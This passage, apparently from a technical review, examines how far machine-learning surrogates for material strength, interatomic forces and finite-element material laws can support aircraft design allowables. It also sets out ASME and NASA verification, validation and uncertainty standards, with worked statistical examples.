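where $z$ is 1.282 for a B-basis value and 2.326 for an A-basis value. The numerator is the 95th percentile of the noncentral $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and it accounts for errors in both the average and the standard deviation. Suppose the tests give an average of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 25 MPa:

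| Specimens | B-basis value (MPa) | A-basis value (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 441 | 400 |
| 30 | 456 | 423 |
| 100 | 462 | 433 |
| Unlimited | 468 | 442 |

The material is the same in every row, so the B-basis value rises by about 15 MPa between 10 and 30 specimens only because the engineer has more information. The A-basis values for 10 and 30 specimens are there to illustrate the arithmetic, because those samples are too small for a real A-basis value. MMPDS (2015), an overview of the US handbook of design values for aircraft metals, gives a minimum of 100 specimens, or 299 if no standard distribution fits. With 299, the strength of the weakest specimen can serve as the A-basis value, because the chance that all 299 are stronger than the material's first percentile is $0.99^{299}$, or just under 0.05.

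A model that predicts only mean strength cannot provide design values such as the B-basis. Two alloys can both average 500 MPa, one with a standard deviation of 10 MPa and the other with 50 MPa. Their B-basis values, calculated from 30 specimens each, would be 482 and 411 MPa.

A perfect prediction of the mean would raise the B-basis value in the example only from 441 to about 449 MPa if the scatter were still estimated from ten specimens. Knowing the scatter exactly, but not the mean, would raise it to 455 MPa, nearly as much as testing 20 more specimens would.

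Training data often omit the scatter measured between specimens. In *DSC curve fingerprints directly encode mechanical properties of aluminum alloys*, Pichlmann, Studer and colleagues (2026) ran three or four tensile tests for each alloy and heat treatment, then trained their models on the averages. A model fitted to those averages cannot learn how much individual specimens vary.

A prediction interval does not give a design allowable. For AISI 4340, a high-strength steel, *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) gives a predicted tensile strength of 1,746 MPa, with a 90% interval from 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. If the misses split evenly, about 5% of cases fall below the lower end. This looks stricter than a B-basis value, which allows up to 10% of the material to fall below it, but the 5% is an average over many different steels. The interval's width also mixes the model's own error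 with real scatter in strength. A B-basis value requires 95% confidence that the limit holds for 4340, which the interval does not provide.

Prediction intervals can have good coverage on average but poor coverage for the strongest steels. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (Boruah, 2026) used 437 samples to predict fatigue strength, the stress that steel can withstand over many load cycles. The 90% intervals contained 91.8% of the measured values overall but only 75.8% in the quarter with the highest predicted strength. If half of those misses were on the low side, about 12% of the steels in that quarter were weaker than the lower end of their interval, instead of the intended 5%. Calibrating each quarter separately brought coverage to between 92% and 94% in all four but made the intervals 12% wider on average.

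### Whether predictions may replace specimens

Current US rules for large aircraft leave little room for replacing tests with predictions. eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* requires strength properties to be based on "enough tests of material meeting approved specifications" to establish design values statistically. At 95% confidence, the required probability is 99% where the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity, and 90% where other members can safely take over the load.

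The rule also allows other design values if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves them. As written, this exception covers the probability levels but not the requirement for enough tests, so a predicted strength would probably still need to be supported by tests on specimens. The rule does not prescribe a statistical method, so a model might help engineers plan the tests or combine data from related alloys. The FAA accepts the MMPDS handbook as a way to comply and describes design values as allowables that engineers adjust, with further tests where necessary, to represent the finished part.

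### Potentials that make materials too soft

Nobody can test specimens of an alloy that does not exist yet, so researchers often compute its properties from the atoms up. The usual high-fidelity solver is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. It is too slow for large numbers of atoms or long simulations. A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for it. The potential predicts an energy $E_i$ for each atom from the types and positions of its neighbours, adds these up, and obtains the force on each atom from the slope of the total:

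$$E=\sum_i E_i, \qquad f_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table, so a researcher can apply them to a new alloy without any training.

Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* that three such potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, tend to predict forces that are too weak. For each of 1,000 compounds, they took ten high-energy arrangements of atoms and fitted a straight line to the predicted forces against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 means no systematic error. With each potential, more than 90% of the compounds had a slope below 1. For one lithium compound, CHGNet's slope was 0.859, so its forces were about 14% too weak.

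The highest predicted vibration frequency was also too low in more than 90% of 229 materials, and most predicted surface and defect energies were too low. Deng and colleagues call this softening, because the predicted energy rises too gently as atoms move away from their resting positions. Near the resting position, the energy is roughly $\frac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$ for a displacement $x$, and the curvature $\kappa$ determines the stiffness. If $\kappa$ were 14% too low throughout, an elastic modulus of 200 GPa would be predicted as 172 GPa. Vibration frequencies, which are proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa}$, would be about 7% too low.

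They trace the bias to the training data, which come mostly from DFT calculations that move atoms step by step to their lowest energy. Nearly all the arrangements in the data are close to that minimum, where forces are small, so the potentials have to extrapolate to arrangements further away.

Their correction multiplies the predicted energy, and therefore every force, by a constant $c$, so in principle one DFT force is enough to determine $c$. For the lithium compound, fitting $c$ to a single arrangement raised the slope to 0.965 and reduced the average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten arrangements reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes this kind of correction as work done separately for each chemical system, so one value of $c$ does not correct a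 potential for every alloy.

Such a correction would remove only about 15% of the average force error across the 1,000 compounds. The correction matters more for stiffness, because random force errors partly cancel over many atoms and a bias does not.

### What newer potentials have changed

By 2026, the best universal potentials had almost eliminated the softening. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, report the average ratio of predicted to DFT force on high-energy arrangements. These are four of their potentials:

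| Potential | Parameters | Training arrangements | Predicted force relative to DFT | Average error in shear modulus (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP-OAM-S | 0.6 million | 113 million | 86.1% | 19.3 |
| NequIP-MP-L | 6.8 million | 1.58 million | 96.7% | 17.6 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 6.8 million | 113 million | 97.3% | 14.9 |
| NequIP-OAM-XL | 32.1 million | 113 million | 97.9% | 14.1 |

The smallest potential is still clearly too soft, although it was trained on about 70 times as much data as NequIP-MP-L, including many arrangements far from the minimum. Biased data therefore cannot fully explain the softening. Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that both data and model size matter, and that size mattered more in their comparison. Deng and colleagues had also seen less softening in MACE-MP-0, the largest of their three potentials.

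Forces that are accurate on average do not guarantee an accurate stiffness. The potential UMA-s reached 98.6% of the DFT force, but its average error in shear modulus was 21.5 GPa, worse than any of the four in the table. *FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports a force slope of almost 0.99, with errors of 11 to 13 GPa in bulk modulus and 12 to 14 GPa in shear modulus. For comparison, the shear modulus of steel is about 80 GPa. The errors are averages over many crystals, so the error for a particular steel could be much smaller or larger, and they measure only the difference from DFT.

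Steel may be harder to model than most materials. Kavanagh and colleagues found energy errors of 27 to 48 meV per atom for compounds containing vanadium, chromium, manganese or iron, compared with 19.7 overall. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of modelling these metals and partly to inconsistent training data. The DFT calculations corrected for interactions between electrons when these metals occurred in oxides or fluorides but not in alloys, and more data with the same inconsistency would not solve the problem.

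### Uncertainty estimates for potentials

No uncertainty method for potentials has proved best in comparisons. Kurniawan and colleagues, whose carbon ensembles gave smaller uncertainty estimates far from the training data, also compared the methods on arrangements similar to that data. Ensembles trained on random resamples of the data best identified the predictions with large errors, but their error bars for forces were often too small, probably because many training arrangements were successive snapshots of one simulation, so resampling hardly changed the data. Dropout gave average error bars about as large as the average errors, or larger. Saving copies of one network during training worked about as well as training 100 networks from different starting points, with a fraction of the computation.

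For diamond, most of the DFT energies fell outside the predicted one-standard-deviation band, which should contain about two-thirds of them. The predicted energy curve also lacked the expected bowl shape around the resting position. An engineer who took the stiffness from that curve would get a wrong value with a misleadingly small error bar. The training data included diamond only with its atoms vibrating at 300 K or more, and those arrangements hardly overlapped with the perfect crystals in the test.

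Another approach combines potentials with different structures and training histories. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, used such an ensemble to decide which DFT calculations to run. For tungsten, a potential trained on 4% of the calculations matched the accuracy of one trained on all of them. This is good evidence that disagreement among the ensemble's members can guide the choice of calculations, but weaker evidence about the size of the errors, because the members may still share a bias such as softening.

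### Learned material laws inside finite-element codes

A finite-element code needs a material law to calculate stress from strain at many points in a part. For elastic steel, this takes one multiplication. Once a metal yields or a composite starts to crack, the stress also depends on the earlier loading, so the code updates a record of the material's state at every load step. Researchers replace these updates with neural networks to save time, but the network's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

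A simple model shows what can happen. Suppose each step adds a new error $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$. Starting from zero, the error after $n$ steps is

$$e_n=\delta\,\frac{1-a^n}{1-a}$$

or $n\delta$ if $a$ is exactly 1. With $\delta=0.1$ MPa and 100 steps, the final error is 1 MPa for $a=0.9$, 10 MPa for $a=1$ and 261 MPa for $a=1.05$. A test that gave the network the correct state before every step would show an error of 0.1 MPa in all three cases.

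How much an error in stress grows or shrinks from one step to the next depends on the material and the loading. An elastic step carries the error forward unchanged. Yielding can reduce it, because the yield limit returns the stress to a fixed level. Damage can amplify it, because a weakened element stretches more and takes further damage.

Measurements so far show moderate error growth over repeated loading. *Machine Learning-Accelerated Time Integration of Plasticity Models* (2026) reports a largest error of 4.8 MPa over 10 loading cycles, with stresses of up to about 900 MPa. Over 100 cycles with randomly varying strain, the largest error was 49 MPa, although most errors at the peak strains stayed below 10 MPa. The longer test also used strain ranges that were new to the model and gave more chances for a large error, so error accumulation may explain only part of the increase.

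One way to avoid accumulating errors is to give the network the whole strain history at every step instead of its own previous output. In *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* (2026), a network of this kind had errors between 0.33% and 1.06% at ten points along a loading path, with no upward trend. But the researchers tested only one path with a one-dimensional material and supplied the correct strains. In a real simulation, a wrong stress changes how the load spreads through the part, so the strains at the next step are wrong too.

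Tests at a single material point leave out this feedback. *Constitutive State-Space Modeling of Path-Dependent Plasticity* (2026) uses them to separate the material law from the effects of the mesh, contact and the solver's search for equilibrium. That is sensible for comparing networks, but an error bar calibrated on such tests does not cover the stresses in a finished simulation. Unfamiliar loading is another difficulty, because an element in a real structure can follow an almost unlimited variety of paths. *Embedding Consistent Recurrent Neural Networks in Finite Element Simulations* (2026) trained damage models on 19,098 paths with two straight segments each, then tested them on paths with three to five segments before using them in a solver.

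### Why random test splits flatter a model

*Citrine Informatics* (2026), a description of a commercial materials platform, explains that scientists tend to measure many small variations of a few successful materials. Randomly splitting a database of such measurements puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so the test mostly measures how well the model recognises materials it has already seen.

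Suppose a database has 100 steel grades with ten batches each. Average strength varies between grades with a standard deviation of 100 MPa, and batches of one grade vary by 15 MPa. A program with no metallurgy in it simply looks up another batch of the same grade and returns its strength. The usual score compares the size of the errors with the spread of the measurements:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the measured strengths}}$$

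A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On a random split, the lookup program scores about 0.96. For a new grade, it can only return the strength of another grade, and it scores about −1 if the two are unrelated.

The remedy is to hold out whole groups, such as all batches of a grade or all grades of a family. For composites, the group could be all panels made from one combination of fibre and resin. *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) credits Meredig and co-workers with introducing this kind of test to materials discovery.

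Volkov and colleagues compared four ways of splitting 1,636 records of steel tensile strength from 594 grades. The intervals come from a separate but similar model, and the family tests left out some small families:

| Held-out group | $R^2$ | Root-mean-square error (MPa) | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average interval width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.859 | 114 | 91.0% | 378 |
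| Whole grades | 0.669 | 175 | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families | 0.113 | 218 | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole data sources | 0.169 | 277 | 37.6% | 412 |

For a new family, the model was barely better than predicting the average strength. The width of the intervals gave almost no indication that predictions had become less reliable. Intervals were only 9% wider for new sources than for random records, while the share of measured strengths falling outside them rose from 9% to 62%. The cause is uncertain for new sources, because they may differ in how laboratories measured strength as well as in the steels themselves.

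Adding metallurgical formulas to the inputs did not reliably help. It raised one model's $R^2$ on new families from −0.03 to 0.22 but lowered another's from 0.24 to 0.10.

Boruah looked for duplicates and near-duplicates in the fatigue data, found none, and concluded that the model's $R^2$ of 0.976 reflects real generalisation. But the check could flag only pairs much closer together than typical neighbours in the dataset, and two steel grades from the same family can easily be further apart than that. The model may therefore have been tested on grades related to those it was trained on, in which case the score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new family of steels.

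One objection is that holding out a whole family is too harsh, because an engineer with a new alloy would normally test a few specimens before relying on a model. Pichlmann and colleagues measured how much this helps. They predicted the yield strength of four aluminium alloys from the heat that a small sample absorbs or releases as it warms up. When the test held out individual heat treatments, the average error was 14.3 MPa. They then held out each alloy completely and added measurements from a few of its heat treatments back into the training data:

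| Held-out alloy | Error with no measurements (MPa) | With one heat treatment (MPa) | With two (MPa) | With four (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA6016 | 178 | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| AA6061 | 59 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| AA6063 | 42 | 41 | 36 | 24 |
| AA6082 | 36 | 21 | 17 | 12 |

One heat treatment was enough to restore accuracy for AA6061 but made almost no difference for AA6063. The 178 MPa error for AA6016 is partly an artefact, because this alloy made up nearly half the dataset and holding it out left little training data. Pichlmann and colleagues conclude that one or two heat treatments can restore accuracy, but this result depends on choosing the best ones, which an engineer cannot identify in advance. The table shows averages over all possible choices. An engineer who needs an allowable has to test dozens of specimens anyway, and can use the first results to check whether the model's predictions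 hold for the new alloy.

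## What simulation standards require

Engineers had standards for judging simulations well before learned surrogates became common, and much in those standards now applies to surrogates too. The main standards, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and NASA, treat uncertainty as central to judging a simulation. But NASA's standard sets no minimum quality for an uncertainty estimate, and it accepts a report stating that no estimate exists.

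### How uncertainty joined verification and validation

ASME formed a committee on verification and validation in 2001. In 2006 it published a guide for computational solid mechanics, the field that includes finite-element stress analysis. In 2021 ASME added uncertainty quantification to the committee's name, giving the abbreviation VVUQ. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how uncertain inputs, numerical errors and imperfect measurements affect a result. According to Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), an article by two ASME staff members, ASME changed the name to highlight the importance of uncertainty quantification when engineers analyse simulation results.

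The three activities belong together because a validation test means little without uncertainties. Suppose the solver gives 240 MPa for the bracket and the strain gauges give 285. The 45 MPa gap could come from the wrong pin load, a coarse mesh, a wrong stiffness or badly glued gauges. If the engineer knows that the mesh, the inputs and the gauges together account for at most 10 MPa, the solver's model must be wrong, but if they could account for 60 MPa, the test can't show whether it is.

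Machine Design illustrates the sequence with an aircraft wing, represented as a tapered beam fixed at one end. The engineer first compares the code's output with exact solutions for such a beam (code verification), then estimates the error from dividing the beam into elements (solution verification). Next, the engineer validates the model against measurements and estimates how all the uncertainties affect the result. The engineer moves on to larger parts of the aircraft only after completing these steps.

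The terms "verification" and "validation" are less clear for surrogates. ASME defines validation as a comparison with empirical data. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) also counts a comparison with a higher-fidelity solver as validation, while Jakeman and colleagues treat tests on held-out simulation data as verification. A supplier could therefore call a surrogate "validated" without comparing it with any measurements, so a buyer needs to ask what it was compared with.

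### The ASME documents and their status

The main document for structural engineers is ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (VVUQ 10, 2019). It provides a common language, a conceptual framework and general guidance for model development, both kinds of verification, the design of validation experiments and uncertainty quantification. A companion document works through an example. Another, ASME's *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification in Verification and Validation* (2021), expands on how to quantify uncertainty and how to explain the results to a decision maker.

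For airframes, an ASME subcommittee has been developing VVUQ 90. Its chair, Torben Syberg of Boeing, describes the approach in *VVUQ 90 Credibility Assurance Framework for Aircraft Structures*. Manufacturers now rely heavily on physical tests to show that an airframe is strong enough. The new document is for companies that want to use simulation beyond what regulators have previously accepted, possibly with fewer tests. Its process has four steps, with a credibility assessment after each. It requires more evidence for more critical applications and less for more mature simulation methods. A company can reuse evidence from an earlier, similar structure if that evidence still applies.

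The subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, is at an earlier, or at least less visible, stage. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has presented his own proposal in a talk, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The subcommittee planned to meet in May 2026, according to ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule*. But ASME's March list of its VVUQ documents (ASME, 2026) includes neither VVUQ 70 nor VVUQ 90, and its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* web page lists both only as subcommittees. Engineers who wanted to apply an ASME standard to a learned surrogate therefore had to adapt the general ones.

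Few of these texts bind anyone by themselves:

| Text | Status | When it is binding |
|---|---|---|
| ASME VVUQ 10 and its companions | Published; ASME calls its portfolio guidance | When a contract, employer or regulator adopts it |
| ASME VVUQ 90 (airframes) | In preparation as of March 2026 | Not binding |
| ASME VVUQ 70 (machine learning) | In preparation as of March 2026 | Not binding |
| NASA standard 7009B | Published in 2024, with 43 requirements | When a NASA directive or contract cites it |
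| NASA handbook 7009B | Published in 2026 as guidance | Not binding |
| The 16 recommendations by Jakeman and colleagues | Research paper | Not binding |

### The validation calculation

ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, VVUQ 20, turns the comparison between simulation and measurement into a calculation. The same arithmetic works for stress. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, set it out in three formulas. The comparison error $E$ is the simulation result $S$ minus the measurement $D$:

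$$E = S - D$$

The validation uncertainty combines the numerical, input and experimental uncertainties, each at 95% confidence:

$$U_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2+U_{\text{input}}^2+U_D^2}$$

The error of the model itself then lies in the range

$$\delta_{\text{model}}\in[E-U_{\text{val}},\ E+U_{\text{val}}]$$

Each part needs its own estimate. For the numerical part, engineers often run the solver on three grids, each finer than the last by a factor $r$, and use the grid convergence index:

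$$U_{\text{num}}=F_s\,\frac{|f_2-f_1|}{r^p-1}$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the results on the finest and the middle grid, and $p$ describes how quickly the results settle as the grid gets finer. The safety factor $F_s$ is 1.25 if $p$ is close to its theoretical value and 3 otherwise. Suppose the bracket's peak stress is 230, 238 and 240 MPa on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. The change shrinks from 8 to 2 MPa, a factor of four, so $p$ is 2. The numerical uncertainty is $1.25\times 2/3$, or about 0.8 MPa. With the larger safety factor it would be 2 MPa.

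Now suppose a simulation differs from a measurement by 0.04, in whatever unit applies, and the numerical, input and experimental parts are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. The validation uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.02^2+0.02^2}=0.03$$

The model's error lies between 0.01 and 0.07. This range excludes zero, so the test shows that the model is wrong, though perhaps only slightly.

If a surrogate with an uncertainty of 0.04 produces the same prediction in place of the solver, the validation uncertainty rises to

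$$\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$$

The range now runs from −0.01 to 0.09. It includes zero, so the test can no longer show that the model is wrong. The model hasn't improved, and its error could now be larger than before.

An engineer who accepts any model whose error range includes zero would therefore reject the solver and accept the less certain surrogate. It is better to set the largest tolerable error for the application in advance and compare it with the end of the range farthest from zero. With a tolerance of 0.08, the solver passes because its range extends only to 0.07, while the surrogate fails because its range extends to 0.09.

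The engineer can often avoid the extra term by running the solver once for each validation test. These tests are expensive, so there are usually only a few, and the solver runs add little to the expense. The difference between surrogate and solver at those points is then known. The surrogate's uncertainty still matters for every design without a solver run, but it no longer obscures the comparison with the measurements.

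The result also applies only to one quantity at one test condition. A result for a bracket with a 5 mm hole is weak evidence about one with a 12 mm hole. ASME's supplement VVUQ 20.1 combines comparisons at several points into one measure, but this doesn't extend the test to conditions without measurements.

### Surrogate uncertainty in an airfoil study

Kirsch and colleagues, of Texas A&M University and Sandia National Laboratories, added the surrogate term in this example to the ASME formula, combining it with the other terms in quadrature. They trained a small neural network to predict the lift and drag of a standard airfoil from two inputs, the angle of attack and the Reynolds number, which depends on the air's speed and viscosity and the size of the wing. The training data came from a flow solver at three Reynolds numbers and angles of −10° to 10°. They used older wind-tunnel measurements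 as the reference.

To estimate the surrogate's uncertainty, they trained and ran the network 100 times. Each run gave predictions at only five random angles, so each angle had three to seven predictions. They took the uncertainty to be the highest prediction minus the average, which was nearly always below 10% of the predicted value.

This measures how much the network's predictions vary from run to run, which is only one part of the surrogate's error. As with an ensemble, an error that all the runs share cancels out of the calculation. The estimate is also too small for a formula that requires 95% uncertainties. On average, the highest of three to seven normally distributed predictions is about 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations above their mean, but a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean.

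In this case the omission probably did little harm. The surrogate's error relative to the wind-tunnel measurements closely followed the solver's, so most of it came from the solver. The relative error was below 20% over most of the range, except for lift near an angle of zero, where lift is close to zero. At most points the error was larger than the validation uncertainty, which suggests a fault in the flow model.

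That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Kirsch and colleagues did not estimate the input uncertainty. They cite limited time and resources and warn that this uncertainty could be significant. They also had to infer the experimental uncertainty from a remark about repeated measurements in the wind-tunnel report. A larger validation uncertainty might have produced intervals that included zero at more points.

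They also used the surrogate at a fourth Reynolds number, 4 million, for which they had run no simulations. It was about as accurate there as at the other three. This tested interpolation, since 4 million lies between two of the training values, and they left predictions outside the training range for future work. The study shows that surrogate uncertainty fits easily into the ASME formula, but estimating that uncertainty properly is hard, and the formula doesn't include a way to do it.

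### NASA's standard after Columbia

NASA developed its standard in response to a 2004 report on how the findings of the Columbia accident inquiry applied to the rest of the agency. An interim version followed in 2006 and the first full edition in 2008. The current edition, from March 2024, covers every kind of model and simulation. It describes what engineers have to do and communicate, but does not prescribe methods.

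Several requirements address the use of a model beyond its tested range, which was the problem with Crater, the formula engineers used to estimate the damage to Columbia. Engineers must validate a model and record its validation domain. Before each use, they must compare the proposed use with the permissible ones. If they go outside the permissible uses or the validation domain, they must attach a warning to the results explaining which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences might be. For Crater, engineers would have had to report that the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile.

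NASA requires records of the uncertainty in the reference data, the model, its inputs, its results and any quantities derived from the results. The derived quantities matter for surrogates that predict whole fields, because an error bar on the pressure at each point does not give the error bar on drag.

Reports to decision makers must include explicit warnings about any violated assumptions, exceeded limits or unmet acceptance criteria, each with at least a rough estimate of its effect. They must also give the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. This requirement would have revealed that the engineer who ran Crater had little experience with it.

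The report must also cover the uncertainty in the results, in one of three ways:

1. A quantitative estimate.
2. A qualitative description, such as "small" or "large", with a justification.
3. A clear statement that neither is available.

Under the third option, an engineer can report a surrogate's prediction without an error bar and still comply. This is much weaker than the view that no safety decision should rest on such a prediction. But it has some value, because a decision maker who reads that nobody has estimated the error can ask for an estimate, while one who sees only "250 MPa" may not realise that anything is missing.

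Many of the other requirements also concern record-keeping. NASA explains that a requirement to record an activity does not make the activity itself compulsory. But the standard does require verification and validation themselves.

Programmes can also modify the requirements if NASA's technical authority approves. NASA (2026), the handbook that accompanies the standard, gives the example of a deterministic model that has no way of handling uncertainty, for which a programme might justifiably drop the requirements on characterising uncertainty. Most surrogates are deterministic once trained, and a programme that applied this example to them would lose the requirements that matter most.

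### Scores from 0 to 4

NASA also requires engineers to assess a model and its results on 11 factors. Five concern the model's development, including the quality of its data, verification and validation. Six concern a particular use, including uncertainty and the sensitivity of the results to the inputs. The standard suggests a scale from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Three of the factors are especially relevant to surrogates:

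| Level | Validation | Match with the proposed use | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the real system in its operating environment, over the full range of operation | Within the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses | Statistical analysis of all outputs, after validated propagation of all known sources |
| 3 | Agrees with the real system in a representative environment | Within the verified range, with minor differences from earlier uses | Numerical estimates for most outputs, after propagation of all known sources |
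| 2 | Agrees with a similar system for some important outputs | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences | Most sources quantified, with simplified propagation |
| 1 | Sound concept, but no successful comparison with data yet | Right type of model, but a first use or a very different one | Sources of input uncertainty described in words |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

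For the validation score, engineers may compare a surrogate with its parent solver, but this comparison cannot give the surrogate a higher level than the solver has reached. If the bracket's solver had reached only level 2, ten thousand solver runs could not raise the surrogate to level 4. This rule accounts for the surrogate copying its solver's mistakes.

However, NASA's minimum condition for agreement is easier to meet with wide uncertainty ranges than with narrow ones, because it requires only some overlap between the ranges of the model and the reference. As in the validation calculation, a less certain model can pass where a more certain one fails, unless the programme has set stricter criteria.

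The standard sets no minimum level for any factor. Each programme chooses its own thresholds, and engineers report any shortfall. The standard also discourages combining the scores, so excellent data cannot make up for a missing uncertainty estimate.

How strictly a programme should follow these requirements depends on the decision. NASA suggests a grid that combines the consequences of a wrong decision with the simulation's influence on that decision. If a wrong decision could kill someone, a simulation with at least moderate influence is a clear candidate for full compliance. Ample test data from the real system reduces the simulation's influence and gives the programme more discretion.

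Engineers can also cover uncertainty with a model uncertainty factor, an adjustment to the results based on past experience instead of data. Suppose actual peak stresses were up to 15% higher than a team's earlier surrogates predicted. If the surrogate for a new bracket predicts 250 MPa, the team might multiply by 1.15 and use 288 MPa, still below the allowable 300 MPa. Engineers must record such factors, including any safety factor meant to cover uncertainty in the model. NASA also recommends, but does not require, recording which uncertainties each factor is meant to cover. Without that record, two people may count the same safety factor against different errors. The approach makes sense for a method with a long history, but a new type of surrogate has none, and a factor borrowed from older methods may be far too small.

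### NASA's guidance on surrogates and AI models

In its 2026 handbook, NASA explains that a surrogate fitted to simulations takes on all the assumptions and limitations of the parent model and adds its own. Machine-learning surrogates that support critical decisions are subject to the same credibility and risk evaluations as any other model.

Surrogates often form part of a chain of models. The handbook gives the example of a telescope, for which a thermal model predicts the temperatures, a structural model uses them to predict how the telescope deforms, and an optical model uses the deformations to predict image quality. NASA recommends applying the standard to each model separately and then to the whole chain. Both steps are necessary. For example, a surrogate for the structural model might pass every test on ordinary temperatures but then receive unusual ones from the thermal model.

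For AI models in general, the handbook recommends examining the origin of the training data, the choices made in building and training the model, and its performance on data independent of the training set. The evidence about the data should address four questions:

- Is there enough training data to fit every parameter with the confidence that the application needs?
- Do the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones?
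- Has the model learned coincidental patterns?
- Are the data so clean that the model will fail on noisy inputs?

The second question is probably the most useful for safety, because failures often happen under abnormal conditions. The first is hard to apply to neural networks. Chavare's bumper-beam network had about six million parameters but learned from fewer than 9,000 displacements. Taken literally, the first question implies that this was far too little data, yet the ensemble's average error was only about 3%. A small average error doesn't guarantee safety, but testing a network on independent cases is more informative than comparing the number of parameters with the number of data points.

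NASA also warns that engineers may be unable to inspect a commercial model or its training data. Even when a developer publishes a network's parameters, the training data often remain private, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible. A buyer of a surrogate may therefore be unable to tell whether a new design lies inside the training range. The handbook's sections on surrogates and AI specify neither a minimum coverage for error bars nor a procedure for testing them.

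### Why a held-out test is not enough

In their 16 recommendations for machine learning in science and engineering, Jakeman and colleagues note that developers usually verify a learned model only by testing it on held-out data. They consider this insufficient because one test does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model.

With a conventional solver, the engineer can refine the mesh and estimate the remaining error from the trend, but neural networks rarely improve at a known rate. These invented test errors for two bracket surrogates show what a single test leaves out:

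| Training runs | Error of surrogate A (MPa) | Error of surrogate B (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.0 |

After 200 solver runs, surrogates A and B have the same test score. A is still improving quickly, so another 200 runs would probably be worthwhile. More runs would help B little, because it has almost stopped improving. It may need a more flexible function or an input that nobody recorded.

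Jakeman and colleagues recommend repeating the training with different data samples, random seeds and starting points, and reporting how much the error varies. If five versions of a surrogate have errors between 3.8 and 4.2 MPa, an engineer can have some confidence in a reported error of 4 MPa. If the errors range from 2 to 15 MPa, the published error may be from the version that happened to perform best.

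The most demanding recommendation is to quantify prediction uncertainty by estimating all six sources of surrogate error, from coarse meshes to imperfect training, and carrying them through to the prediction. Engineers should do this for the conditions in which the surrogate will be used, and agree beforehand with the people who rely on it how much uncertainty is acceptable. For a forecast of sea-level rise in 2100, Jakeman and colleagues suggest the limit might be 1% of the predicted mean, and they expect aerospace design to need much higher accuracy.

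A related recommendation is to define the conditions for verification, tuning, validation and actual use separately, and describe how they differ. If the laboratory tested only brackets with 5 mm holes and the new bracket has a 9 mm hole, recording both sizes makes the extrapolation obvious before anyone calculates an error bar.

Nobody can yet fully follow the recommendation on uncertainty. Jakeman and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a model's structure are hard to quantify, that validation experiments rarely cover all conditions of use, and that uncertainty in purely learned models still needs significant research. An engineer can already follow the advice on repeated training, which takes some computing time, but cannot yet get a complete uncertainty estimate for an unfamiliar design.

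### Whether a high score means a small error

Szabó, an engineer whose company develops simulation software, criticizes the ASME and NASA standards for assessing credibility, which depends on whether engineers carried out the right procedures. He argues that decision makers need reliability, meaning accuracy in the particular quantity on which the decision rests. For example, if engineers must report every margin of safety for a spacecraft to within 3%, he says a team could comply fully with the standards and still not know whether it had met that target. He regards NASA's 0 to 4 scores as ratings of process maturity that do not quantify the error in a prediction.

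The uncertainty score measures how thoroughly engineers estimated the uncertainty, whatever its size. Suppose two surrogates both predict a peak stress of 250 MPa in a bracket, and both earn level 3 for uncertainty because the engineers propagated every known source. If the standard deviation is 5 MPa for the first surrogate and 30 MPa for the second, the failure probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.068. The bracket is therefore about 85 times as likely to exceed its allowable stress in the second case.

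The argument goes too far as a criticism of the standards as a whole. The calculation in VVUQ 20 gives a numerical range for the model's error in a specific quantity, although only at the test point. NASA's standard requires a separate statement on uncertainty alongside the scores. Szabó is right that a team can meet this requirement without a numerical estimate, but a team that provides one gives the decision maker much of what Szabó asks for. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he argues that older finite-element codes were not designed for reliability and that buyers should hold software suppliers to stricter technical criteria.

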